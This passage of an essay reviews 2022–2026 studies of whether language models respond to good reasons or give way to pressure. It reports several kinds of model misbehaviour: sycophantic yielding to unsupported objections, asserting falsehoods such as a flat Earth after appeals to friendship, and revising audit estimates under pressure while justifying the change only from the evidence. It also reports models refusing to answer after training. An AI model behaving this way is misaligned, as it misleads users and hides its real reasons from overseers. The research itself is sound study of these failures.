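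High scores would not show receptivity either, because a model could achieve them by predicting what persuades people, as the fraudster with the fake text messages does. One version of Labruna and colleagues' method scored each reply for six strategies, including attacks on someone's reputation, distraction and manipulative wording, and predicted that the reply with the higher average would win. It was right about 61–63 per cent of the time.

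Some researchers have tried to measure the effect of an argument's quality separately from its rhetoric. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, decide legal questions after reading arguments. It found suggestive evidence that the substance of the arguments influenced the decisions. But the effect was statistically significant in fewer than a third of the set-ups, so the results don't support a general conclusion.

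### Judging debates

Debates about factual questions are useful because researchers know which side is right. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

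About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also get American policy on them wrong. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. In a separate experiment, human judges did not improve after questioning a single adviser who defended only one of the statements.

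The results for the models were mixed:

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

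The paper's title overstates the contrast. GPT-5.2 did improve, and most of the models already got so many answers right that they had little room to improve. Even after the debates, the humans were right only slightly more often than chance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, failed most clearly, dropping to about chance.

To make the starting points more alike, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. When given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after the debates, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. This decline is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 may have found the false side more convincing, or it may have been following its instructions, in which case its answers weren't attempts to judge the debate.

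To control for superficial cues, the study had the same model argue both sides under the same word limit and presented each debate with the arguments in both orders. Length and fluency are therefore unlikely to explain the humans' improvement or GPT-5.2's. But a model that is right both before and after a debate may have relied on what it already knew, so the changes are more informative than the final scores.

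### Training a model on its own judgements

If a model can recognise good arguments, rewarding it for producing them might improve its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google.

They first checked how well the small model judged arguments, using 15,000 pairs that people had rated for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose the same argument both times. When it did, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time. A much larger model from the same family did only slightly better, at 80.4 per cent. But the small model had no consistent preference for 33.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 10.7 per cent for the large one. Both models agreed with people most often when people strongly preferred one of the arguments.

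De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had the small model write eight answers to each, arguing from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. The model compared its own answers in pairs, and training rewarded the answers that won. To avoid rewarding answers for their position or length, the researchers showed the model every pair in both orders, treated contradictory verdicts as ties, and subtracted points from longer answers.

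The training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas from another test, reordering the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent. The model also used "must" and "should" much more often and gave fewer vague answers to people asking for advice.

The model's moral judgement did not improve. It chose the correct moral of a fable slightly less often than before (53.4 per cent of the time, down from 56.5). When it read about everyday conflicts from each side in turn, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, almost as often as before. It also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them the easiest way, by starting from the user's premises.

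They trained only this small model, so larger models might respond differently, and they ran each version of the training only once. No humans rated the arguments the trained model wrote. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that a model that can judge arguments will make better decisions once it learns to write arguments it rates highly.

### From judging arguments to answering them

The evidence supports at least partial receptivity to reasons in the strongest models of 2026. Their judgments of arguments match experts' judgments far more than chance would explain, though the style of the arguments may account for some of that agreement. The evidence for small models is much weaker.

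Reactivity, or acting on what one recognises, is harder to assess from these experiments because in most of them the model only had to evaluate someone else's argument. When a user objects to a chatbot's answer, the chatbot also has to decide whether to keep that answer. It could rate the objection as weak in a test but still give in to it in a conversation.

Carro and colleagues found a sign of this difficulty when they put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel. They gave two copies one belief about the topic and the third the opposite belief, had all three judge a debate, and then let them discuss it. During the discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. The size of the majority was poor evidence about who was right,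 because the researchers had largely determined it by assigning the beliefs. The strength of the other side's arguments wouldn't explain why judges in the minority gave way so much more often, though some judges may have found those arguments more convincing.

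## When models give way to invalid objections

Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models tend to repeat users' views back to them. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues found that ten models changed 46 per cent of their answers after challenges such as "Are you sure?", which lowered their accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Many models have since become harder to sway, and researchers have begun to vary the argument, the source of the pressure and the model's uncertainty separately.

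An invalid objection gives no good reason to change the answer it is aimed at. When a model often drops correct answers after such objections, there are three possible explanations:

- The capacity is missing. The model cannot tell that the objections are bad.
- Bias overrides the capacity. The model can tell, but it is so ready to change its answers that it changes them anyway.
- The model defers reasonably. It is unsure of its answers and treats disagreement as a sign that it may be wrong.

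People often defer to others for good reason. Suppose a junior doctor thinks a rash is probably measles, and a passing dermatologist says it isn't but has no time to explain. The junior doctor would be sensible to reconsider, because dermatologists are usually right about rashes. A model that defers for this kind of reason is tracking reasons, even if the person it defers to is wrong. On the capacity reading, a model could have been careless only if its bias overrode its capacity to track reasons.

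The 2023 experiment can't exclude any of these explanations. All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. But the challenges were the same for right and wrong answers, so the models can't have learned from them which were wrong. They may have been less sure of their wrong answers, or done better on a second attempt. The wording mattered too. "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57 per cent of answers, compared with 24 per cent for "Are you absolutely certain about that?" The first may sound more forceful, but it also expresses disagreement, which can be a reason for doubt.

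### Bad arguments without social pressure

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to measure how a bad argument affects a model's answer when no user insists on it. They told a model to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new conversation, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, remarked that "this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and asked again. They used 2,052 questions from MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects.

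Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, dropped 17.5 per cent of its correct answers and GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4 per cent, while Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B dropped 97.3 per cent. Ten-sentence arguments swayed two smaller Qwen models about 10 percentage points more often than one-sentence arguments, but length had no clear effect on most of the others. In a further test that varied which model wrote the arguments, the model being challenged accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the results and the model writing the arguments accounted for 12 per cent.

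These results show that models can give way even when no user insists, though the remark that the reasoning supports another choice may still have sounded like an endorsement of that choice. They don't show whether the models lacked the capacity to track reasons, because Nikeghbal and colleagues never showed them a sound argument against a wrong answer.

Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41 per cent of the wrong arguments, far more than any other model. Its refusals probably had little to do with whether it could answer the question correctly, since it refused slightly more often on questions that it got wrong.

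Nikeghbal and colleagues also repeated the test with a note saying that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. This was true, but the note omitted that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for that answer. Every model gave way more often, by 7 percentage points on average, and Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 64 to 83 per cent. The arguments were identical, so their quality can't explain the increase. The increase may still be rational, because someone who learns that he once argued for a different answer has some reason to be less sure of his present one.

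For each question, the researchers then selected the argument that had changed the most models' answers. Qwen3.5-9B gave way to 69 per cent of the selected arguments, up from 46 per cent, while GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21 to 24 per cent. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers selected the arguments using the same models they reported on. But the size of the increase differed so much between these two models that an argument's content seems to affect some models a good deal and others very little.

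The rate also varied by subject, averaging 81 per cent across all the models for moral disputes and 21 per cent for elementary mathematics. A model can usually check a sum, so reasonable deference is a poor explanation for the mathematical cases. It is a better explanation for other subjects, especially as the models had hedged more at first on the questions where they later gave way. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, so the models had less opportunity to check anything than they often have in practice.

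### How sure the model was beforehand

To find out how much of this is due to uncertainty, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same questions again and again before challenging them. Each question had ten possible answers, and each model answered it 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4). They then calculated the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are:

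H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts in which the model chose answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its attempts equally between two answers.

For the challenge, Guo and colleagues offered the model four of the answers, including the correct one. After the model chose, they asked it to decide between its choice and a fifth answer, which was always wrong. The table gives the percentage of cases in which models switched to the fifth answer, for questions they had answered consistently (H = 0) and inconsistently (H > 0).

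| Model | Economics, consistent | Economics, inconsistent | Medical diagnosis, consistent | Medical diagnosis, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Average of all seven | 10.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |

Uncertainty clearly contributes, since Llama switched eleven times as often on economics questions when its earlier answers had varied. But this is not evidence of reasonable deference, because a model that lacked the capacity to grasp the reasons for its answers would probably also answer inconsistently and be easy to sway.

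Guo and colleagues call the switches on consistent questions "pure sycophancy" and attribute them to training on human approval. That label is too strong, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer, and they counted every switch, including switches from one wrong answer to another. They also didn't compare the models with versions from before that training. The consistent cases do make reasonable deference a less likely explanation, because a model that never varied its answer showed no sign of doubting it. Either of the other two explanations could still be right.

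A second experiment comes closer to separating deference from bias. In some conversations, the message said that a panel of senior economists had suggested the new answer. This made Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral model switch more often, even on questions they had answered consistently. GPT-5.4 switched at nearly the same rate as before on questions it had answered consistently. The panel's opinion mainly affected its responses when it had been uncertain, much as an expert's opinion would affect a sensible person.

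### Disagreement about moral questions

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and Wang and Koch measured how likely each model was to give each number. These dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a change of view isn't necessarily a mistake, and the experiments can only show what makes models change.

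How far a model moves depends partly on the distance between its own view and the one it hears. When given an argument for a position one or two points from their own, models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it, but they moved only 7 to 24 per cent of the way when the position was four or more points away. Adjusting for another model's ratings of the arguments made little difference, which suggests that the gap wasn't just due to worse arguments for the more distant positions.

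Wang and Koch regard this as a bias that models have picked up from people, because a view is no less likely to be right when it is far from one's own. That seems a little harsh, since a single argument may justify a small change of mind but not a large one. The pattern largely disappeared in a check with 17 factual questions, but that is too few to establish that it is specific to moral questions.

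In another experiment, the researchers told each model that someone had previously given an answer it did not favour. GPT-4o adopted the answer 91 per cent of the time when told that it had given the answer itself, 44 per cent when told that the user had, and 17 per cent when told that another AI had. The five newest or most resistant models adopted answers attributed to them only 12 to 42 per cent of the time. The researchers gave no argument for any of these answers, so the models can't have adopted them by misjudging an argument.

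Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original view. Most models still favoured the planted answer in 26 to 47 per cent of the cases in which they had adopted it. The message with the new argument also repeated the claim about the earlier answer, so the models may have been responding to that claim again rather than stubbornly keeping a view they never really held.

Finally, they set up groups of four copies of the same model. One copy gave its view, and the other three argued for assigned positions. Two weaker models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence with each additional opponent. Five stronger models kept or gained confidence when two copies opposed them, as long as the third agreed with them. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost confidence only when all three copies opposed them.

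Solomon Asch's conformity experiments found something similar in people, who resist a majority much better if they have one ally. But in Wang and Koch's groups, an ally brought an argument as well as a vote. The models may have been influenced by the number on each side, which would be a bias, or they may have found that one good argument on their side was enough, which would be a sensible response to reasons. We can't tell which from this experiment.

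### The same evidence, with pressure in opposite directions

A model that raises an estimate after someone calls it too low may have rechecked the evidence and found that the estimate was too low. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this explanation by pressing models to raise and to lower the same estimates. The study covered recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in twelve settings, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned.

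Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, it had to estimate how much money a manufacturer's customers would fail to pay. Management had recorded $850,000, but the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. When management offered only an explanation, the models stayed at or near the audit team's figure. When management added three supporting documents, the models moved towards its figure, and the shift was significant in all but one setting.

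Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving a reason. This person was either the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm, or the manufacturer's chief financial officer (CFO). The table shows the percentage of estimates that changed after comments from the partner and from the CFO.

| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
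|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94 | 100 | 42 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 |

A polite request to confirm or revise the estimate changed very little in ten of the twelve settings, so a second look doesn't explain these results. Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma raised their estimates when the partner called them too low and lowered them when he called them too high. The evidence was the same each time, so it doesn't explain the difference. Opus and the GPT-6 models gave way almost only in the cautious direction, raising their estimates, usually back to the audit team's figure. They would have looked almost immovable if the partner had only called their estimates too high.

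It is harder to rule out that the models were deferring reasonably. The CFO benefits from a low figure and the partner doesn't, so it makes sense to discount the CFO's opinion. The reviewer from another firm had no stake in the figure either, and swayed the models about as much as a colleague did. Even Gemma's response to the CFO is defensible, since a CFO who says that an estimate is too low is speaking against the company's interest. This selectivity suggests that the models can assess a source to some extent. But auditing standards don't treat an unsupported opinion as evidence, and a partner's opinion hardly seems enough to justify changing every estimate. Wang doesn't try to explain why the models changed their estimates, and the cases have no correct answer that would show whether the changes were mistakes.

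More pressure didn't always make the models give way more. In some conversations, the partner mentioned that the associate was the front runner for promotion, or the CFO mentioned a job opening at the company. The models then changed their estimates less than after an irrelevant remark of similar length, and they often reported the job opening as a threat to their independence. The praise in both hints may explain part of the effect, because another message praising the work also made models give way less.

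When models did revise an estimate, they usually justified the new one from the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the person who had objected. Anyone who read only the justification would think the evidence had prompted the revision.

### Claims that are hard to doubt

A model that gives way is more revealing when the answer is obvious, because deference then makes little sense. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to persuade models of five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, told the models that their convictions were only patterns in training data, and used the models' concessions against them, but offered no specific evidence for any of the claims.

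The tests covered eight models in late 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Every model gave way at some point. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. After one such appeal, a DeepSeek model said that the Earth was flat and that there was "nothing left to hide behind".

Some of the newer models rejected these appeals and pointed out what was wrong with them, but later gave way to an argument from scepticism. Sokol and colleagues first got a model to concede that it couldn't check its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning. They then argued that the model had no grounds for rejecting any claim, including the false one.

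The study shows that models can give way to invalid objections, but not how often they do. A model counted as giving way if it agreed or suspended judgement in any of five runs. Some messages also demanded that the model state the claim plainly and without caveats, so a model may have been following an instruction or playing along. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so.

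Appeals to friendship are the clearest case. They are no evidence about the shape of the Earth, so giving way to them can't be reasonable deference. The models probably didn't lack the capacity to track reasons either, since they had first rejected the claim and given good reasons against it. The remaining explanation is bias, unless the models were only playing along.

The sceptical argument is different because philosophers have disagreed for centuries about how to answer it, and a student who can't answer it is still right to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. According to Sokol and colleagues, the models held on to a claim while they had a rebuttal and dropped it when they ran out. They may have been able to judge each argument well enough but unable to see that an argument can be wrong even when one can't find the mistake. If so, they lacked part of the capacity to respond to reasons. People might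 do no better in the same conversation, but the study didn't test any.

Developers have been training models to withstand this kind of pressure. Sokol and colleagues mention that OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and that Anthropic describes using synthetic training data to make Claude Opus 4.7 less sycophantic when users push back. This training may be why newer models hold out for longer, although the study can't confirm it. It could make a model better at recognising bad objections, or just less willing to change its answer for anyone.

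## Whether models change their answers for evidence more than for pressure

Training a model to resist bad objections may also stop it from accepting good ones. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested for this with trivia questions. They had two small models argue about the answers and scored each reply by whether it and the replies that followed from it gave the right answer. They then used these dialogues to train models to resist wrong answers, accept right ones, or both.

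Before training, Llama-3.1-8B kept a right answer 27 per cent of the time when another speaker argued for a wrong one, and it gave up a wrong answer for the right one 59 per cent of the time. Training it only to resist persuasion raised the first figure to 55 per cent but cut the second to 19 per cent. Training it both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones raised the first figure to 62 per cent and kept the second about the same, at 60 per cent. Some larger models trained only to resist refused to answer questions at all.

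It is less clear whether the model with balanced training was following arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96 per cent of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, which is a good sign. But they didn't measure the quality of the arguments, so the model may have just picked the answer it rated more probable.

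### Training against sycophancy

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, examined the same problem in four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their questions came from four datasets, which cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), little-known facts (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and mathematical word problems (AQuA). They used four conditions:

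- Baseline. The model answers the question and gets no reply.
- Pressure. The user says he thinks the answer is something else, which is always wrong, and asks whether the model is sure.
- Evidence. The model receives a reference note that supports the right answer, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia or a worked solution.
- User-voiced evidence. The user presents the same note as his own opinion, starting with "I think".

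Ma and colleagues define rational updating as the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after seeing evidence, and unsupported yielding as the share of right answers that it drops under pressure. In one of their examples of rational updating, a model says that Tchaikovsky composed a certain violin concerto, reads a note that attributes it to Max Bruch, and corrects itself.

Before any further training, the two Llama models dropped more than 70 per cent of their right answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets. Gemma dropped 50 per cent and Qwen dropped 17 per cent. All four corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their wrong answers after reading a note, but only 40 to 56 per cent when the user said what was in the note. If the models had simply sided with the user, they should have corrected more answers when the user said it.

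Some of this discounting looks sensible, because a factual claim deserves less trust as one person's opinion than as a reference note. A worked solution is equally good whoever presents it, and in three of the four models, the user's voice lowered the correction rate much less on the mathematical problems than on the claims to verify. Llama-3.1-8B's rate, for instance, fell by 2 percentage points on the problems and by 24 on the claims. But Gemma's rate fell by 24 points on the problems, and the user's voice did not lower any model's rate on the questions about misconceptions, which are also factual.

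Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. One set of pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, another rewarded correcting a wrong answer after evidence, and a third combined the two. Training on the first set made models yield less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct itself after at least one version of the evidence. On the dataset of claims to verify, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often after a reference note.

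Training on evidence alone could do the opposite. On the mathematical problems, it made Llama-3.1-8B correct itself 15 points more often after a note, but also yield to pressure 12 points more often. Combined training worked better, though in seven of the 16 combinations one measure still improved while another got worse. Qwen, initially the most resistant model, yielded more often on all four datasets after training against pressure. When Ma and colleagues trained it on the better replies without the worse ones for comparison, it yielded less often on three of them.

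Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence are hard to separate because they depend on many of the same parts of the network. On the questions about misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 artificial neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating, far more than would be expected by chance. But they found these neurons by comparing the network's activity with and without a follow-up message, so some of the overlap may reflect the effect of getting any message at all.

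### Sensitivity and bias before and after training

A model that yields less and also updates less may only have a higher threshold for changing its answer. To check, we can use the updating rate as H and the yielding rate as F in the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c). The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the two datasets with the most questions.

| Questions | Training | H (corrects after evidence) | F (yields to pressure) | d′ | c |
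|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known facts | None | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Little-known facts | Against pressure | 0.77 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 0.08 |
| Little-known facts | Combined | 0.81 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
| Claims to verify | None | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.52 | −1.10 |
| Claims to verify | Against pressure | 0.26 | 0.58 | −0.85 | 0.21 |
| Claims to verify | Combined | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.63 |

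Training against pressure had very different effects on different tasks. It made the model much more selective on little-known facts. On claims to verify, it mostly raised the threshold for changing an answer, but it also made the model somewhat less selective. The mathematical problems fall in between. Ma and colleagues count them as a trade-off because the model updated 18 points less often, but it also yielded 26 points less often and became more selective, with d′ rising from −0.30 to about zero. Their count of trade-offs therefore overstates how often training made models less selective.

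These values are rough, partly because Ma and colleagues report the original rates for one set of questions and the changes for another. The "after training" rates in the table are the sums of the two, so nobody observed them directly. H and F also come from different questions, since a model can only correct answers it got wrong and only abandon answers it got right.

A negative d′ doesn't show that the model found pressure more convincing than evidence. The pressure message named an answer the model could adopt, whereas the model had to work out what the note implied. The study also had no neutral follow-up to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. Most importantly, every note supported the right answer. A model that believed any note would have had a perfect updating rate, so the study can't show whether models distinguish good evidence from bad.

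### Users who are right but give no reason

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using the same messages whether the user was right or wrong. A typical message told the model it was wrong, claimed some expertise and asked it to change its answer to a particular alternative. The study used only questions that a model answered the same way every time.

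GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, depending on the kind of message, and gave way to wrong users at most 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96 per cent of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which left little difference to measure.

None of the messages contained an argument, so the GPT-6 models must have done well mainly by re-examining the question, although when users cited a textbook, a model might also have recognised that the book was real. A high d′ in this experiment is good evidence that a model doesn't merely obey, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow a user's reasoning.

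Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. Only Llama's sensitivity improved, although the instruction should have helped any model that could distinguish such reasons from pressure. When users claimed authority, Llama gave way to 11 per cent of those who were wrong, down from 97, and to 38 per cent of those who were right, down from 99. Its original rates were so extreme that the size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-6 Luna mostly became more reluctant to change its answer for anyone, and its d′ fell by 0.37 after plain disagreement.

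In a second experiment, the models worked in customer support and were allowed to change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. The users applied much the same pressure as before. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and carried out at least 98 per cent of the confirmed requests. This suggests that Llama can resist pressure when a clear rule defines what counts as a reason and it has the relevant fact. The experiment doesn't show how Llama would handle harder cases, because all the scenarios followed one template and Llama had already handled them correctly without pressure.

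How much a model can write before it answers also matters. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models whether they were sure and gave them either 96 or 1,024 tokens to reply. With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.22. With the long limit, the rates were 43 and 14 per cent, and the d′ was 0.93. So a model can look unselective because the experiment cut off its reasoning. Lee also found that altering the model's internal activity could stop it abandoning right answers, but also stopped nearly all its corrections. The model could not reason before replying in that test, so the two behaviours may be easier to separate in longer replies.

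### Evidence and pressure about the same claim

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, varied evidence and pressure independently. One of their 36 scenarios tests the claim that a patient should receive antibiotics for an illness that could be viral or bacterial. The evidence is a new laboratory result showing a dangerous bacterium, and the pressure is a message from the clinic's director saying that antibiotics should be prescribed today. A model sees both, either one or neither, with a control message replacing whatever is missing. The director may ask only to hear the final decision instead of demanding antibiotics. The model may read, instead of the laboratory result, that the file contains a provisional decision to prescribe antibiotics, which also favors antibiotics but adds no new finding. In half of the scenarios, the evidence and the pressure count against the claim.

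This design lets Guo and Cui measure the effect of evidence with pressure held constant, and the effect of pressure with evidence held constant. When a model had to support the claim, oppose it or say it was uncertain, they scored each effect as the share of comparisons in which the answer moved in the expected direction minus the share in which it moved the other way. Scores could range from −1 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 for evidence and 0.12 for pressure, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.20 and 0.02. Both models responded more to evidence than to pressure, though not very strongly to either.

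The results changed when the models had to recommend an action. Evidence then had almost no average effect on Qwen (−0.04), while pressure still had an effect of 0.18. A model that recognises what the evidence supports but recommends what the director wants would have receptivity without enough reactivity. But in another run of the same scenarios, Guo and Cui found that Qwen's recommendations depended more on evidence than on pressure, so this pattern may not be stable.

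When Llama had to state a probability, pressure moved its answer an average of 9 percentage points in the opposite direction from the one requested. Guo and Cui saw something similar when they told a third model, Gemma3-12B, not to yield to pressure. Gemma followed the pressure less, but the total change that pressure caused in its probabilities grew by 7 points, because they now often moved the other way. A model that lowers its estimate because the director wants a higher one isn't tracking reasons either. Telling Gemma both to resist pressure and to update on evidence worked better. Evidence then had a considerably larger effect on it under pressure.

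### Speakers with something to gain

A speaker's motive can be a reason to discount what he says, as with the chief financial officer who stood to gain from a low estimate. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgements with those of rational models, which calculate how much a listener should learn from a speaker with a given motive. In controlled experiments from cognitive science, the language models discounted biased speakers much as people do.

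The models did much less well with sponsored online adverts, partly because other information in the adverts distracted them. An intervention that made the speakers' intentions and incentives more prominent brought the models considerably closer to the rational predictions. If that intervention works like a reminder, the models probably had an ability they were not using on the adverts. These failures matter even if the models have the ability, because an advert may be closer than a tidy experiment to what a model encounters in practice.

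A speaker can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models about 30 controversial historical, political and religious topics, with and without a few short arguments for one side. When the arguments appeared in a single paragraph before a yes-or-no question, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took the side they supported on 60 per cent of the topics, up from 13 per cent without them. Llama 3.3 70B went from 10 to 43 per cent.

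To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments about other topics. For Llama 3.3 70B, the increase disappeared, so the model wasn't just agreeing with whoever seemed to want agreement. But in conversations that presented the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as having already agreed to each argument, arguments about a different topic of the same general kind worked just as well as relevant ones. Gemma's apparent earlier agreement may have influenced it more than the arguments did.

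Even Llama's response may not have been reasonable. Almost any controversial position has a few decent arguments for it, so learning that someone can list five should not change one's mind much. The study had no weak arguments for comparison, and its questions have no agreed answers, so it can't show whether the models changed their answers too much.

### Revising by the right amount

Bayes' rule says how far a new piece of information should change a probability. For an answer that a user disputes, it can be written as

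odds that the answer is wrong, after the objection = odds beforehand × (how often users object to wrong answers ÷ how often they object to right ones)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time on some type of question, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 4. Users object to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. An objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it raises the odds that the answer is wrong to 3 to 4. The chatbot's confidence should fall from 80 to about 57 per cent, and it should keep its answer. If it had started at 55 per cent, the same objection would have lowered its confidence to 29 per cent, and it should have looked for another answer. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, an objection should not change the chatbot's confidence.

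Most of the experiments above can't test this, because they only count changed answers. A chatbot whose confidence in its answer drops from 80 to 57 per cent looks the same as one that ignores the objection. Probability reports like those Guo and Cui collected are more informative, but a proper test must also establish how strong the evidence is. According to Ma and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues' *BASIL* (2026) moves towards such a test by defining sycophancy as inappropriate Bayesian updating.

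Wu and colleagues' comparison with rational models comes fairly close to such a test. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites parallel research on people, in which a Bayesian model best described how they take an adviser's aims into account.

*Represented but misread* provides another partial test. Most model families gave the stated share of AI-written texts too little weight before their later training and too much after it. When that share rises from 20 to 80 per cent, a Bayesian judge would multiply the odds that a text is AI-written by 16. The size of the models' error also depended on how the question was worded, which would make no difference to a model that applied Bayes' rule.

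### What follows if training moves only the bias

If training makes a model less willing to change its answer but no better at distinguishing sound objections from invalid ones, whether the model improves depends on how often users are right. The invented model changes its answer after 99 per cent of sound objections and 70 per cent of invalid ones. If nine in ten objections are sound, it responds correctly 92 per cent of the time, and moving it to a neutral threshold would lower this to 82 per cent. If only half are sound, the same move would raise the share of correct responses from about 65 to 82 per cent.

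If the model's sensitivity was already high, the earlier version could track reasons but gave way to pressure anyway. If its sensitivity was low, the new version just resists changing its answers, even when given good evidence.

Training that weakens a model's response to both evidence and pressure is worse, because the model loses some useful corrections without becoming more selective. If it later ignores a good reason, we can't assume that it could have responded, even if an earlier version did. The d′ values in this section are based on how models changed their answers, not on what they recognised, so the damage could be to receptivity or to reactivity. Asking the trained model about the same note in a new conversation would help show which.

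## Whether the reasons themselves guide the model's answers

Suppose a chatbot passed every test described so far. It corrects 406 to 408 after a good argument and keeps 408 after a bad one, whoever the user is. It would then track reasons, but a pocket calculator also does so within its narrow field. The calculator's answer changes when the numbers change, but not when a user argues with it. Few people would say that reasons guide a calculator, or that it could be careless. So selective behaviour may not be enough to show that reasons guide a model's answers, and philosophers disagree about what else is needed.

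### Answers without commitments

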